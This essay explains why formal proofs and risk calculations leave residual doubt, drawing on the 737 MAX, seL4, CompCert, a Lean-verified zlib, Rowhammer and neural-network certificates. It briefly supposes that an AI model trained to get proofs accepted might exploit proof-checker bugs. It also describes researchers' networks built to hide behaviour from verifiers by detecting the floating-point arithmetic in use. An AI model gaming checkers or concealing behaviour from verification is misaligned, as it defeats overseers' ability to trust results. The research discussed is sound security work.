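Benjamin and colleagues want developers to leave a margin for risks that the model omits. For example, if a spacecraft is required to lose its crew at most once in 500 flights, and experience suggests that the true risk of a new design is five times the calculated risk, the calculated risk should be at most one loss in 2,500 flights. The ratio comes from other systems, so the margin is an estimate based on past results.

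### Different teams, different answers

A calculated probability also depends on who does the calculation. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Kurt Lauridsen and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams largely agreed on which accidents would be the worst, but their frequency estimates for some accidents differed by orders of magnitude.

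The teams had to choose which failures to include, which data on pipes and valves to use, and how much credit to give to operators and safety equipment. The effects of these choices multiply. If a calculation multiplies four numbers together, and one team's value for each is three times as high as another's, its result will be 81 times as high.

The agreement about the worst accidents may be enough for someone deciding where to spend money on safety, but it isn't enough for a regulator who must decide whether the plant meets a limit of, say, one fatal accident in a million years. For the regulator's decision, a second team should repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's answer. The difference between the results is often a better guide to the uncertainty than the range either team reports, because each team usually calculates its range as if its own choices were correct.

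### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before engineers calculate how often a failure will happen, they have to judge how bad it would be. Bloomfield and Rushby count this hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone steps in building a critical system. For the 737 MAX, Boeing had to judge what would happen if MCAS, the automatic system behind both crashes, pushed the nose down when it shouldn't.

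The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated this failure as "major" in normal flight. Under FAA guidance, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to failures rated catastrophic, so the "major" rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it within about four seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement, but not the sensor fault that caused it in the accidents. That fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, which made it harder for the crews to see what was wrong. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and found the result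 catastrophic.

The calculated crash risk depended heavily on this assumption. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew recovers, the fault causes no crashes. If one crew in ten does not, it causes one crash per million flight hours, which is 1,000 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure. Better data on the sensor's failure rate would hardly change that result.

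After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. It also did its own risk calculation, which predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the software. The FAA concluded that the software needed correcting, but it let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. The House committee published the FAA's calculation in December 2019.

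A large risk over the life of a fleet can look small over a few months. Suppose the fleet will eventually consist of 5,000 aircraft that each fly for 30 years. Fifteen crashes over that lifetime would be a rate of one per 10,000 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were flying after the first crash. In four and a half months they would complete about 130 aircraft-years, which at that rate gives a 1.3% chance of a crash. These figures are illustrative, not the FAA's, but they show how a regulator could find the wait acceptable.

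The short operating record suggested a much higher risk. When the first aircraft crashed, airlines had been flying the 737 MAX for 17 months and had fewer than 250 of them, so the fleet had accumulated under 400 aircraft-years. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, but a rate of one per 10,000 aircraft-years was plausible only if the first crash had been very bad luck or the new instructions would make pilots far better at recovering. The second aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019. Its crew had switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, as instructed, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand.

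## Checking what a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of a system, meets a written specification. A risk analysis can leave out a failure that nobody thought of, but such a proof covers every input and every order of events that its conditions allow. Anyone who relies on the proof still has to find out what those conditions are.

### Two motors that must not run together

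Suppose a machine has two motors that would injure a worker if they ran at the same time. A small program controls them. It starts with both motors off and handles requests one at a time by these rules:

- If someone asks to start motor 1, switch it on if motor 2 is off. Otherwise do nothing.
- If someone asks to start motor 2, switch it on if motor 1 is off. Otherwise do nothing.
- If someone asks to stop a motor, switch it off.

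The claim is that the two motors are never on together. This is true at the start. If it is true just before a request, it is still true afterwards, because a request to start either motor switches it on only if the other is off, and a request to stop a motor can't make the claim false. The claim is therefore true after any number of requests. There are four possible requests, so the proof covers about a trillion different series of twenty requests, more than anyone would test.

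Even so, both motors could run together in a real machine if one of the proof's conditions is false.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The specification describes the danger | Motor 1 keeps turning for two seconds after the program switches it off, and motor 2 starts in that time |
| The program handles one request at a time | Two processors handle two requests at once, and each finds the other motor off |
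| The compiler translates the program correctly | The translated program switches a motor on before it checks the other one |
| The hardware obeys the program | The contacts of a relay weld together, and motor 1 never stops |
| The machine in use is the machine in the proof | A mechanic swaps two wires or installs an older program |

An engineer could handle the two-second delay by adding a speed sensor and letting motor 2 start only when the sensor shows that motor 1 has stopped. A new proof could cover the delay, but it would depend on the sensor working correctly, and the sensor might stick at zero. The specification also doesn't require the machine to do its job, so a program that never starts either motor satisfies it.

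Computer scientists use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts that must be right for a proof to hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes it as including the specification, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and the tools that check the proof.

### The published conditions of seL4

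Few projects state their conditions as openly as seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Its developers proved that the original version, about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. In their paper, *seL4*, they assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a more detailed list. The main conditions are:

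- About 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors are correct. Other types of processor need a similar amount.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and start it in the right state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly. A faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel.

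The proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program might therefore work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

The seL4 developers have also removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, by using an automatic tool to prove that the machine code matches the C code. This works only with the right compiler settings and on certain 32-bit Arm and RISC-V processors. Anyone who runs seL4 on a 64-bit Arm board still relies on the compiler.

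With this list, a reviewer can concentrate on about 1,500 lines of code, the hardware and the drivers instead of the whole kernel. One part of the proof needs more trust than the rest, because the developers had to work out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own use of memory safe, and the proof checker can't detect a missing condition.

### Bugs found in verified software

Searches for bugs in verified software show how much proofs achieve. Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Yang and colleagues, who tested 11 C compilers and found more than 325 bugs. They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that its main steps preserve the meaning of a program.

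Six of those 11 bugs made CompCert produce wrong code without a warning. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. All six bugs were in the front end, which reads the C code before the proved steps begin. Two more arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor allowed a number too large for the 16 bits available in an instruction.

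The testers found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation steps, though they had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to part of the front end. The testers found no wrong-code bugs in the new version after six years of processor time.

Unverified compilers have improved since then. In a later test, CompCert and two ordinary compilers, GCC and Clang, each translated a million random programs without a detectable error. By the rule of three, the upper bound for each compiler is about 3 wrong translations per million such programs. The test no longer shows a difference between the verified compiler and the others, but CompCert's proof also covers programs unlike those the random generator produces.

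Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months studying three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on every change. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Proved protocol, which keeps the copies consistent | 0 |
| Unproved code that connects the protocol to networks, disks and users | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
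| Specifications | 2 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about its environment. One server crashed when it received part of a request, because its code relied on every request arriving from the network in one piece.

One of the bugs in the tools could make the guarantee worthless, although none of them crashed a server. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, the tool that ran it could miss the error message and report success. It then accepted any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. The package also came with incompatible libraries that made the proof program crash, so a user could have received a "verified" program that had never been checked.

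For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. The comparison favors the verified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users to report bugs. Still, all four had protocol bugs, while a long search found no protocol bugs in the verified ones. This is probably because a bug in proved code survives only if an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it.

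### A compression program written and proved by AI

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved properties of it in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. To hide that the code was verified, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation before having a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran the program about 105 million times in 19 hours on deliberately odd inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two faults that the proof did not cover.

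The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum is too large for a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more data than that into memory. The other fault was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which no proof covered. That code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a false size could make the program run out of memory and crash.

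The theorem about compression could not have excluded either fault, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand. It is also weaker than it may sound, since a program that copied the data without compressing it would satisfy the theorem. The agents had proved other theorems too, but a reader has to look at each one to know what it covers.

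The program that checks the proofs can also be wrong. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed an error in its kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof. A malicious program could use the error to make the kernel accept any statement, even a false one. A separately written checker did not have this error, but the researcher who found the error showed that a single fake proof could exploit both it and a different error in the second checker.

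In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a fake proof that Lean had marked as correct. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for cutting a piece of text at an impossibly distant position. One gave an empty result, and the other gave the whole text. Any statement can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The proof used an option that trusts the compiler, so the kernel was not at fault this time. Lean's command for listing what a proof depends on showed this extra assumption.

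Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. An honest mathematician is unlikely to find such errors by accident, but an AI model trained to get its proofs accepted might find them. Anyone who receives a proof from a model should therefore run that command and check the proof with a second program.

### Rowhammer

Most proofs about software hold only if memory keeps what the program stored there, and a physical effect called Rowhammer can break this condition. A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks, so the chip renews it many times a second. If a program reads the same rows of memory over and over, neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits change before the chip renews them. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google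 used the effect to let an ordinary program take control of a computer.

A proof about a kernel may show that no program can write to memory without permission. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads memory it is allowed to read, and this changes nearby bits that no instruction has written to. The proof is still valid for the chip it models, where reading memory doesn't change nearby bits as it does on the real chip.

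Cosmic rays can also flip bits, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. That estimate helps little against Rowhammer, because an attacker can cause the failure on purpose. Chip makers have added protections, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Some supporters of formal verification want to model the physics of the chip and prove that programs never read memory in a harmful pattern. That would remove one condition, but the new proof would hold only for chips that match the physical model.

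### What a neural-network certificate asserts

For neural networks, the most common kind of proof is a local robustness certificate. It concerns one input *x*\*, such as a photograph, and a small distance ε. It asserts that

label(*x*) = label(*x*\*) for every *x* within distance ε of *x*\*.

The distance is often the largest change to any single number in the input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with small colour images, each made of 3,072 numbers, in which ε is one step of brightness out of 255. Each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, so one certificate can cover as many as 3³⁰⁷² images.

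A certificate can hold even when the network's label is wrong, and the two networks in this test label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The certificate also does not cover new photographs, since a picture of the same cat from another angle differs by much more than one step.

Suppose a developer tries to certify 1,000 random images and succeeds with 900. Each of the 900 certificates is a guarantee, but the 90% success rate is only an estimate of how often the developer would succeed with future images. That estimate depends on future images resembling the sample.

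### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact numbers, but real computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. For example, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right can give 0, because a standard 64-bit floating-point number can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, while computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Chips that run neural networks do many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions can vary between runs.

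*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that rounding could invalidate certificates. Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, so they should matter only for inputs very close to the boundary between two labels. Szász and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can make them matter much more. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour on a chosen type of computer. The hidden behaviour never appears in exact arithmetic, and the networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

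A certificate would also hold on the real computer if the verifier could show that the network's score for its chosen label always exceeds the other scores by more than the largest possible rounding error. Szász and colleagues argue that proofs about the network as it runs take far more computation than proofs that assume exact arithmetic. The network could also be built with fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. For now, anyone who receives a certificate should check whether it applies to the network computed with exact arithmetic or to the network on the computer that will run it.

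The competition's organisers face the same problem when a tool reports a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical deviations, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other reported a counterexample to it. In 2026 a counterexample refuted a proof only if it violated the property with no numerical tolerance, as computed by one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case may still give a different result on another system.

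### The size and kind of problem

The competition also shows what sizes of network people ask current verifiers to check. Its networks range from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 138 million.

| Task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a simulated drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable |
| Classification of sentences | about 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
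| Collision avoidance for aircraft | about 13,000 | The advice meets set rules in given flight situations |
| Prediction of power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of physical and safety limits stay small |
| Recognition of objects in photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when some pixels change slightly |

The tools may be unable to solve a task on this list. A tool gets no points if it runs out of time, and the largest network has only 18 tasks, with six hours for all of them. Verifiers also make mistakes, and a wrong answer loses as many points as 15 right answers gain. Some tasks contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claim a proof where none exists.

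A successful proof may cover less than the task's name suggests. In the drone task, a second small neural network approximates the drone's motion, so the proof is about that approximation. In the sentence task, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies them. The task's designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The proof does not apply to a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

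Large language models have billions of parameters or more, far more than the largest network in the competition. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that methods for proving robustness were limited either in the number of neurons they could handle or in how many input numbers could change. The competition's largest network shows some progress on size, but the properties being checked are still statements about input and output numbers. Nobody has defined a harmful chatbot answer precisely enough for this kind of proof to rule one out.

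### Perseverance and the Mars record

Critics of mathematical guarantees for AI often cite Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in February 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that the landing computer's software was free of internal faults. This did not prove that the rover would land safely, because a torn parachute, a boulder or a defective transistor could have ended the mission even if the software worked perfectly.

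The critics add that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that programming errors account for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, removing every programming error would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%. The 50% figure is roughly right for all missions since 1960, but it includes many early Soviet ones and is a poor guide to Perseverance's risk. Before Perseverance, NASA had tried to land on Mars nine times and failed once, not counting two small probes lost with the failed lander.

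The second figure depends on what counts as a programming error, and a proof would prevent only some such errors. The Mars Climate Orbiter, one of two Mars missions NASA lost in 1999, flew too close to the planet because a program on the ground gave thruster data in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds its written specification required. An attempt to prove that the program met this specification would have failed and exposed the error.

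Investigators thought the Mars Polar Lander most likely crashed because its software mistook a false signal from the unfolding landing legs for a touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software's written requirements did not mention these false signals, so a proof that the software met its requirements could have succeeded without preventing the crash.

### Eight steps and where aircraft fail

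Bloomfield and Rushby describe the engineering of critical systems in eight steps, which show how much work lies outside the proof:

1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the sensors and the people involved.
2. State what the system should do in that environment.
3. Look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
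5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard. Engineers call this requirements validation.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the argument and evidence that the whole system is safe enough to use.

Engineers go through the steps more than once. For example, a fire-suppression system added to protect the electronics can itself fail dangerously, so they have to return to the hazards and requirements.

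A proof about a program belongs to step 7, verification. Bloomfield and Rushby say that mistakes in this step have caused no modern aircraft accidents. They attribute all such accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, to step 5, though mistakes in earlier steps may have contributed. They presumably mean accidents caused by the aircraft's own systems, since pilots and weather cause others. They don't list the accidents, so readers can't check how they classified the difficult cases.

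Aviation achieved this record with very little formal verification. Its engineers rely mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but evidently work. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, proofs about aircraft software would have prevented few or none of those accidents, though they might make step 7 cheaper. Most software gets much less checking than aircraft software, and proofs can remove many more faults from it, as the results for compilers and distributed systems suggest.

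Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for machine learning because engineers do not know in detail how a trained network works. If the model is general-purpose, steps 1 to 5 are difficult too, because its developer does not know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby find that the guaranteed safe AI proposal addresses only steps 1, 4 and 7. They consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important and the most likely to go wrong.

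For the machine with two motors, step 3 should include asking how long a motor keeps turning after the program switches it off. Someone could find this out by watching the machine for a minute, but not by rechecking the proof. If the answer is two seconds, step 5 should show that the safety requirement must cover whether the motors are turning, not just whether they are switched on.

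## Combining a proof with the chance that its conditions fail

The proof about the two motors rules out an accident as long as the program handles one request at a time, the relays switch as commanded and the other conditions hold. The worker beside the machine needs a risk estimate that also covers the times when a condition fails. A short calculation gives that estimate if somebody can say how likely such a failure is.

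### The basic inequality

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most *b* when its conditions hold, and that at least one condition fails with probability *d*. Harm can happen with the conditions true or with one of them false, so

P(harm) = P(harm | conditions hold) × (1 − *d*) + P(harm | a condition fails) × *d*.

The first probability on the right is at most *b*. The proof gives no information about the second, so without other evidence the only safe value for it is 1. Therefore

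P(harm) ≤ *b*(1 − *d*) + *d* ≤ *b* + *d*.

With *b* = 10⁻⁹ and *d* = 10⁻³, the bound is 0.001000001. A perfect proof, with *b* = 0, would lower the bound by one part in a million. Halving *d* would roughly halve it.

The true probability may be well below the bound, because a failed condition doesn't always lead to harm. A relay may weld shut at night, when nobody is near the machine. If an engineer can show that harm follows a failed condition at most one time in ten, the bound becomes *b* + *d*/10. Showing this takes evidence from outside the proof.

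The proven bound and *d* must cover the same period. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes 10⁻⁵ over 10,000 hours of use. A relay can weld at any time, so its share of *d* also grows with use. A mistake in the specification is in every machine of that type from the first day, or in none of them, so its share does not grow with use.

When a proof has several conditions, *d* is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a wrong specification at 1 in 1,000, of swapped wires at 1 in 2,000 and of a compiler error at 1 in 100,000. The sum is about 1.5 in 1,000, and using a verified compiler would lower it by less than 1%. In a large safety argument with many layers, the sum quickly grows too large to be useful, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend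 adding up doubts as a general method, though they still use it for some kinds of argument.

Safety engineers have a version of the inequality. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) consider an expert who will say only that the failure probability is below *y*, with doubt *x*. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so the overall failure probability is *x* + *y* − *xy*. To support an overall figure of 1 in 1,000, an expert who claims a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 would have to be 99.91% sure of that claim.

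Few experts are that sure. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three had strong doubts about it. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. But when the researchers averaged over all the failure probabilities these nine thought possible, the result was about 1 in 100, because the remaining 10% of doubt raised the average to that limit.

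The proof supplies *b* but not *d*. Developers can sometimes prove one of the conditions, as seL4's did for the compiler, but that proof has conditions too. Eventually the conditions depend on something that a person measured, tested or judged, so *d* is an estimate, and a guarantee about the world always contains one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, call this "the inevitability of uncertainty" and expect safety arguments to keep needing expert judgment.

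### How often scientific arguments are wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same reasoning to scientific reports about catastrophes. Instead of asking whether a proof's conditions hold, they ask whether the report's whole argument is sound. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out or because somebody made a slip in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

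P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even if the reported risk is zero, the total is still one in a million. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, a reported risk of 10% would become about 9.99%.

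To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most of the retractions were for honest mistakes. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher.

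Ord and colleagues also consider 1 error in 1,000 a reasonable figure for simple calculations. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but seem unlikely to be many orders of magnitude better.

Models and theories fail too. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown.

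Their main test case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. One influential analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. It was based on cosmic rays, which collide in space all the time. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, forming stars would absorb some of them and explode, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

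The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The 0.3% isn't the chance of a disaster, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Something like this happened with the collider's safety case. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. The experts had missed this flaw, but correcting it did not reveal a larger danger. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

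The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main risk analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, though physicists had published no figure. Ord and colleagues worked out how reliable the analysis would have to be. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the analysis has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues saw no argument for a figure that low.

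They did praise the analysis for using three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which seems incompatible with being stable. And if they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. These three share some physics, so the chance is higher, but it should still be well below 1%.

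### Whether a general error rate fits a particular argument

The error rates above come mainly from biomedical papers and hospital wards, so they may be far too high for an argument that several teams of physicists have checked line by line, and far too low for a hurried one. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the same difficulty with software. Engineers know that certain methods reduce faults on average, but they can infer little from this about one program, "because the particular can be very different from the average".

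Ord and colleagues agree that analysts have to estimate error rates case by case and that these rates may be lower in the hard sciences. They also accept that some tiny probabilities are trustworthy, such as the odds of winning a lottery. Doubting the lottery calculation should barely raise the estimate of a player's chances, because 100 million tickets can't all have a good chance of winning one jackpot. No similar limit applies to the risk from a new kind of physics experiment.

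The objection is right that 1 in 1,000 is only a starting point, which an assessor who knows how an argument was checked should adjust. But to justify the reported risk of one in a billion, the assessor would need evidence that the chance of a flaw and a resulting catastrophe together is below one in a billion, and nobody has a record of a billion safety arguments to compare with. Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own paper is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that the report's 10⁻⁹ is right and only a 10% chance that their 10⁻⁶ is, the average is about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the reported risk.

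### A small chance of error at every step

An AI system that acts in the world may take millions of steps, and its world model can be wrong at any of them. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose someone has proved that a system will meet its safety specification for *n* steps if the world model is right, and that the model is wrong with probability at most *e* per step. Then the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

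(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a model error per step | Number of steps | Probability of meeting the specification is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 1 million | 37% |
| One in a billion | 1 million | 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 37% |

A robot that takes ten steps a second reaches a million steps in 28 hours and a billion in about three years. The 37% is a lower limit, because many model errors will be harmless. When *n* times *e* is small, the formula gives nearly the same result as the basic inequality with *b* = 0 and *d* = *ne*.

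The formula also requires *e* to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If *e* limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, every run of a million steps could contain exactly one error, and the guaranteed probability would be zero instead of 37%.

Finding a value for *e* is harder. One source is a record of the model's predictions. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that *e* is below one in a billion takes 3 billion predictions, all correct. A thousand robots that each check ten predictions a second could collect them in three and a half days. But the record would cover only what the robots' sensors can measure, in the places they visited during that time. A system that searches for plans that look good in its model may also tend to choose plans that lead to situations where the model is wrong.

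Physics is another possible source. Dalrymple and colleagues think that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that engineers might one day verify a world model against them. They add that even perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to measure because they can't deduce them from physical laws alone.

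Developers can also lower *e* by making the model's predictions less specific. For example, the model could predict only that a pedestrian will move in some direction at no more than 12 metres per second, which is almost never wrong, instead of predicting that the pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed, which often is. But a car that relies on the less specific prediction has to keep much further away from people, and on a busy street there may be no route that the verifier can approve.

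### The "possibly perfect" component

A proof with a modest *d* can be much more valuable if it concerns a backup system. Littlewood and Rushby's example is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement allowed the system to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, doubts about how the software was developed raised the judged failure probability tenfold. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

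Engineers can't just multiply the failure rates of two such channels, because some emergencies are hard for both, and a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely. Littlewood and Rushby showed that they can multiply two other numbers. One is *p*, the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. The other is *q*, the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has four steps:

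1. The plant is unprotected only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. If the simple channel has no faults, it never fails, so the plant is protected.
3. If the simple channel has a fault, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does.
4. A fault in the simple channel is there on every demand or on none. Knowing about it therefore gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this one.

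The probability that both fail is therefore at most *p* × *q*. Formal verification is evidence that *q* is small. A valid proof doesn't make *q* zero, because "perfect" here means that the channel never fails dangerously, and a channel that meets a wrong specification still could. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

The result depends on several conditions:

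- Testers measure *p* with demands that occur as often in the test as in real use, and they can recognise a wrong response. This is feasible down to about 1 in 10,000.
- The simple channel has never failed a test. A single failure shows that it isn't perfect, and engineers then have to replace it.
- The channels share almost no equipment.
- The assessor's doubts about the two channels are unrelated, or the calculation allows for the connection.

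The last condition is easy to miss. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* points out that an assessor's beliefs about *p* and *q* will not be independent. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood what the plant needs. If they did, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1%. If they did not, *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%. The correct method is to average the product of *p* and *q* over the two cases, which gives about 50 failures in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the average *p* by the average *q* instead gives about 6.

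Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C*, the probability of a mistake that affects both channels. They assume that such a mistake makes the whole system fail for certain, so that

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*.

In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 100. The product *p* × *q* is then 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. That is 50 times lower than for the complex channel alone, and it requires only 99% confidence that the simple channel is perfect. Raising this confidence to 99.99% through further verification would reduce the total only to about 1 in 100,000, because *C* would remain. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a value below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, however good the evidence looks.

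An assessor who prefers confidence levels to averages can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", as Littlewood and Rushby put it. Someone who is 95% sure that *p* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *q* is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The remaining 15% doubt is a *d*, and it matters far more than the 10⁻⁸ bound.

### Lowering *d*

When *d* is much larger than *b*, money spent on a tighter proof is wasted. An operator can often do more by monitoring the conditions while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some assumptions of a world model to hold only part of the time, and want people to be able to monitor the relevant parts of the model during operation. If a monitor detects failed conditions and stops the system before anyone is hurt, only the failures it misses count towards *d*.

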